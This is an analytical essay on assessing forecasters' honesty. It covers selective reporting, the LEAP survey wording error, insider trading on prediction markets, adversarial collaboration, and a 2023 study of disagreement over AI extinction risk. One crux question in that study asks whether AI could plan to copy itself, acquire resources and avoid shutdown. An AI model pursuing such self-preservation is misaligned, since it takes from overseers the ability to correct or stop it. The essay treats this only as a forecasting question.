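METR released a new set of tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Manifold's question allowed a new set to count if it was a clear successor and its tasks were comparably difficult at the same length. Traders could still argue about whether the new set qualifies because, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),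 METR added more open-ended tasks as well as longer ones.

### Advertising the hits

Someone who registers forecasts of 20 independent events, each with a 10% chance of happening, has an 88% chance of getting at least one right and can then be credited with predicting it. Registration therefore helps only if readers can find all 20 forecasts.

Groups can do the same with people. The AI Futures Project reported that three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey, but it named only those who had agreed to share their names. That doesn't bias the reported results if people choose before they know their scores. Even if these were the best three of ten staff who took part, luck alone would have put them at around 38th, 75th and 113th, so the results probably reflect some skill. The project also said which questions they had done worst on. Lifland, who decided how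 the questions resolved, committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard.

### The 23% in the LEAP survey

People can agree on what happened and still dispute what a registered number meant. Cotra forecast that the AI companies' yearly revenue rate would be $17 billion at the end of 2025, and it was about $30 billion. She had misread the question as asking for total revenue during the year, which was close to $17 billion. She then realised that this hadn't caused the error, because she must have reached her figure by multiplying the survey's starting figure. If she had written down her method, she wouldn't have had to reconstruct it.

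The LEAP panel's 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 is a harder case. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* separates three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" in 2030, and what percentage of panellists will choose it. The survey asked for the percentage, but a footnote described the answers as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text presented them as the chance of rapid progress.

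The share of the panel that a panellist expects to choose "rapid" can differ a lot from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average expected share is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. That is the best answer under the squared-error scoring that the institute used, while scoring by absolute error would favour 20%. If a panellist with the same expectations about colleagues answered 23% under squared-error scoring, they would think rapid progress only about 4% likely.

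Few people do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster admitted that he had answered the wrong question, and others probably did too, so nobody can tell from the 23% what respondents believed. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the error had little effect on its main findings. It had asked about the panel because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal suggests asking for both the plain probability, which shows what people believe, and the prediction about the panel, which can be scored.

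### Distant deadlines and insiders

A forecast for 2050 may not be tested until after its author has retired, so the author risks little by registering it. Prediction markets can also understate the chance of a distant event. At 4% interest, 39 cents invested at the end of 2026 grows to $1 by the end of 2050. If a market pays no interest on stakes, even a trader who is certain of an event in 2050 shouldn't pay more than 39 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, and the price will look like a 39% chance.

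Forecasters can register nearer milestones and say how reaching each one would change their distant forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone relying on long timelines should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. If AI reaches a milestone and the forecaster neither updates the forecast nor explains why not, readers can question the forecast well before 2050.

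Some people know the outcome early. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* that in May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential search data to win more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. He allegedly bet on who would top Google's list of trending people and placed new bets as the internal figures changed. Earlier that year OpenAI dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

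Insider bets can make a prediction market's price more accurate, and according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, the platforms had courted insiders for that reason. But a price doesn't show who is trading or what they stand to gain, so readers can't fill in a sheet of interests for it. Ordinary traders who keep losing to insiders may also leave.

Insiders who can change the outcome are a bigger problem. Polymarket now bars people from trading on events they could influence, but a chief executive can still publicly forecast that his company will launch a product by June and then choose the launch date himself. If the product launches by June, readers learn that he kept a promise, but little about how well he predicts things he doesn't control.

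## Adversarial collaboration between forecasters who disagree

Forecasters who register forecasts alone choose their own questions, so they can leave out any they might get wrong, which are the ones an opponent would choose. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree on the test before anyone knows the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as a replacement for the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, which rarely settled anything.

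### Linda the bank teller

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, used adversarial collaboration to study the Linda problem. Experimenters describe Linda, who was politically active as a student, and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be both a bank teller and a feminist. Many people choose the second answer, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman saw this as a reasoning error. Ralph Hertwig thought the effect would disappear if people estimated how many women out of 100 fitted each description, and if the wording were clearer. He argued that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group.

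Hertwig proposed two clearer phrases, "and are" and "who are", and Kahneman disputed his predictions. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. Asking for numbers out of 100 didn't remove the error by itself, but the error disappeared with Hertwig's phrases once the experimenters removed some unrelated questions. Hertwig and Kahneman published the results together but interpreted them differently.

They also suggested a procedure for others. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Cory Clark have since developed it, and the combined version has five steps:

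1. Each side describes the other's view until the other accepts the description as fair.
2. They look for a question on which they predict different results.
3. They agree on a test, and write down what each outcome would mean and which results would change their minds.
4. An arbiter keeps the data and the written predictions, and can publish with one side if the other drops out.
5. They publish jointly, whatever the result, and each side can add its own interpretation.

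Clark, Tetlock and two colleagues explain in *Keep your enemies close* (2022) that registration isn't enough because a scholar working alone can still choose definitions that protect a favourite theory from refutation. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, connects adversarial collaboration to her idea of severe testing, in which a test supports a claim only if it would probably have exposed the claim's faults.

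Adversarial collaboration is older than its promoters thought. In an *Erratum* (2001), they reported that Edwin Locke had told them about a similar study he had run with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether people work harder for goals they helped to set. Joint experiments traced most of that dispute to how each laboratory gave its instructions. Agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee a lasting result, though. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one later attempt to replicate the Linda study, with mixed results and no support for Hertwig's point about ambiguous wording.

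### Two theories of consciousness

In April 2025 *Nature* published a much larger test by the Cogitate Consortium. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts are connected, and they place it mainly at the back of the brain. Leading supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance. Laboratories committed to neither theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

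The workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the researchers found little sign of the second burst. The integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Activity there did last that long, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony.

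Neither camp gave up its theory. Workspace theorists questioned whether the disappearance of an image was a good moment to test their theory, and integrated information theorists suggested that the recordings might have missed the synchrony. Relations outside the project got worse after early results came out in 2023, when 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly to protest news reports that presented it as a leading theory.

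Kahneman would probably not have been surprised, since a lecture he gave on the method carries the motto "People don't change their minds" (Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*). But readers can now judge each camp's excuses against a list of its failed predictions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of scholars who had completed such projects, found that the most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. The survey left out people whose collaborations collapsed, so its results probably make the method look better than it is.

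### Two months of argument about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was closer to a debate than to a full adversarial collaboration, because its organisers chose the questions and rewarded people for arguments that persuaded others. AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, a broader category that includes extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

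Critics offered explanations other than stubbornness. One participant said that discussion tailed off over the months. Another did not notice anyone with much expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander thought that many participants were meeting the arguments for the first time, and that a couple of months, split with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb those arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a follow-up to test these explanations. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament and 11 people worried about AI, and had them argue through April and May 2023. Participants wrote on a private forum and had a video call with one opponent every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction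 or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | Nine superforecasters, two subject experts | AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of catastrophe at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of catastrophe at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
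| Chance of AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of some very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about five points, but argument caused little of that. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six clearly credited the discussions, which had led him to think that AI might take over without killing everyone.

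Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the other side's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had written. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave similar odds of serious harm over a thousand years (bottom rows of the table). Several sceptics objected to being called sceptics, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

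### Looking for a question that would move both sides

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. In an ideal case, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but they agree that it is 90% if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it doesn't. They differ only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so they will agree in 2030, when they know whether it happened.

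The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. None was close to ideal. The best question was whether METR, the testing organisation, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could make workable plans to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%.

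For a typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, the question would close very little of the gap. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If METR finds these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, leaving them 30.3 points apart. If it doesn't, Yael would fall to 19.4%, leaving them 19.2 points apart. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake 15%, which the researchers blended into about 22%. The expected gap is then

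0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

which is about one point less than before. Even that point depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about what METR will find. If both gave it 31.5%, the expected gap would stay at 22.7, because Yael's two possible forecasts average out to her present one. Opponents therefore need questions on which they predict different results, and agreeing that a result would be important is not enough.

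Some questions would push the groups further apart. The worried participants said they would lower their estimate to about 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their own. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said this wouldn't affect them at all. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group planned to follow people like themselves. The answers fit both loyalty, which Hutmacher and colleagues' emphasis on identity would predict, and a sensible reliance on people whose reasoning they trust.

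Participants couldn't always agree on what a result would mean. Ten of the 22 said that global economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerous power, others as a sign that people had kept AI under control. Both camps could cite it as confirmation if it happens, so the procedure has them write down their interpretations first.

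One question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the remaining Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%. AI did it in 2026, which seems to settle the question. By their own forecasts, this should hardly change either group's views on extinction. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The median worried participant put it at 20% and about 24%, so the proofs should slightly reassure that group.

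*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates this study above similar forecasting projects because it lists cruxes and measures how much disagreement each explains. The critique still faults the study for not giving readers a complete argument or model behind the numbers.

### Common ground between two rival scenarios

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. The AI Futures Project answered with "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", which disputes six of the paper's claims, including that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals.

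That November, members of both camps wrote an article together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They also agree that AI might keep failing at everyday tasks for years, and that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it came soon.

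That last point shows that much of the disagreement is about dates. But the two camps followed only part of Kahneman's procedure. They described each other's views and published jointly, but had no arbiter, no test and no list of results that would count against either side. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they find a middle ground hard to reach, and argue that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

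According to a comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. That period ends this month. Supporters of *AI 2027* could argue that this has happened, since agents can finish a day's programming unaided, while Narayanan could reply that Altman was still copying and pasting to deal with his email in August. Choosing an arbiter and defining "work out of the box" in advance would have prevented that argument.

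### Naming the result that would change your mind

Adversarial collaboration can show something about motive because the forecasters agree in advance how much a given result should change their forecasts. Ben, the investor whose wishes doubled the odds he gave, could explain away bad news unless he had already agreed that it was bad. If he has written down that a failed trial would lower his forecast to 43%, and the trial fails, he has to lower it or explain why he hasn't.

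A forecaster's willingness to name a result that would change their mind is weak evidence against motivated belief on its own, because they can choose a result they hardly expect to see. Suppose two forecasters both give AI catastrophe a 20% chance. Carla says she would drop to 5% after a result that she gives a 1% chance, so she will almost certainly end up at 20.2% instead. David says he would drop to 14% after a result that he gives a 40% chance, and rise to 24% otherwise. David's promised drop is smaller, but he is much more likely to have to lower his forecast in public.

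Refusing to take part is also weak evidence of motivated belief. Clark, Tetlock and their colleagues say that researchers are often reluctant at first, and an honest forecaster may be busy or dislike the opponent. If 80% of motivated forecasters and 60% of unmotivated ones would refuse, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3.

The strongest evidence comes from how forecasters respond when the result they named occurs. Someone who changes their forecast as promised, against their own interests, has done what a strategic forecaster would try to avoid. A forecaster may still have a good excuse for not changing, such as a flaw in the test that nobody foresaw, so it matters whether they could have raised the objection beforehand. Workspace theorists, for example, could have questioned the value of watching for an image's disappearance when they agreed to the prediction.

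People are also bad at predicting their own reactions, even without a motive. Worried participants in the 2023 study mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts because of growing political attention. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. Participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if two AI disasters occurred, the second worse than the first. The median among worried participants was 37% when they were asked to spend ten minutes on the question and 17% when they were asked to spend an hour. A forecaster who doesn't update as promised may therefore just have made the promise in a hurry.

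One sceptic noticed a bias in his own forecast during a call, when he said there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. He realised that if he expected to raise the forecast, it was already too low, so he multiplied it by ten. Few people notice this unless an opponent asks what would change their minds.

### Small groups, late answers and shared interests

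With 11 people on each side, one person can move a median. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their participants to test how much the ranking of cruxes depended on who took part, and most of the sceptics' ranking was noise. How participants were chosen also limits how far the results apply. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the worried participants, and the organisers looked for people who were good at collaborating. Stubborn or evasive forecasters, whose motives readers most want to test, are the least likely to be invited or to accept.

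Most of the cruxes will resolve in 2030, and the main question will resolve in 2100. Even the best crux would close only about 5% of the gap between the forecasters, so someone whose forecast depends on wishful thinking could update honestly on every agreed test and still end up with nearly the same forecast.

An opponent can't expose a motive that both sides share. If two analysts who own stock in AI companies disagree about whether office work will disappear in 2028 or 2031, neither has a reason to suggest 2045. Both camps in the *AI 2027* dispute have an audience that wants to hear about the future of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book. Neither camp would gain from concluding that nobody can say anything useful about the subject.

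The most serious limitation is that people who don't change their forecasts may be right not to. A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%, and two months of conversation provided nothing close to that. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that participants mostly exchanged arguments and learned few new facts.

The disagreement itself could still count as evidence, because a very different answer from an equally good judge with the same information is some reason to doubt your own. One sceptic doubled his forecast for this reason after seeing that most people's forecasts were higher. Under Christensen's rule, each side can hold firm only if it has a reason to trust itself more that doesn't depend on the argument about AI. Superforecasters could cite their accuracy and safety researchers their expertise, but the Forecasting Research Institute's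 *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* found no overall difference in accuracy between the tournament's superforecasters and its experts, which weakens both reasons.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the many species that died out after cleverer ones arrived. Either starting point could be reasonable, but a wish could have led someone to prefer it years before the study began. Little and Nunnari call this kind of motivated reasoning nearly impossible to detect. An opponent can't detect it either, because someone who chose a starting point this way would still keep every promise to update.
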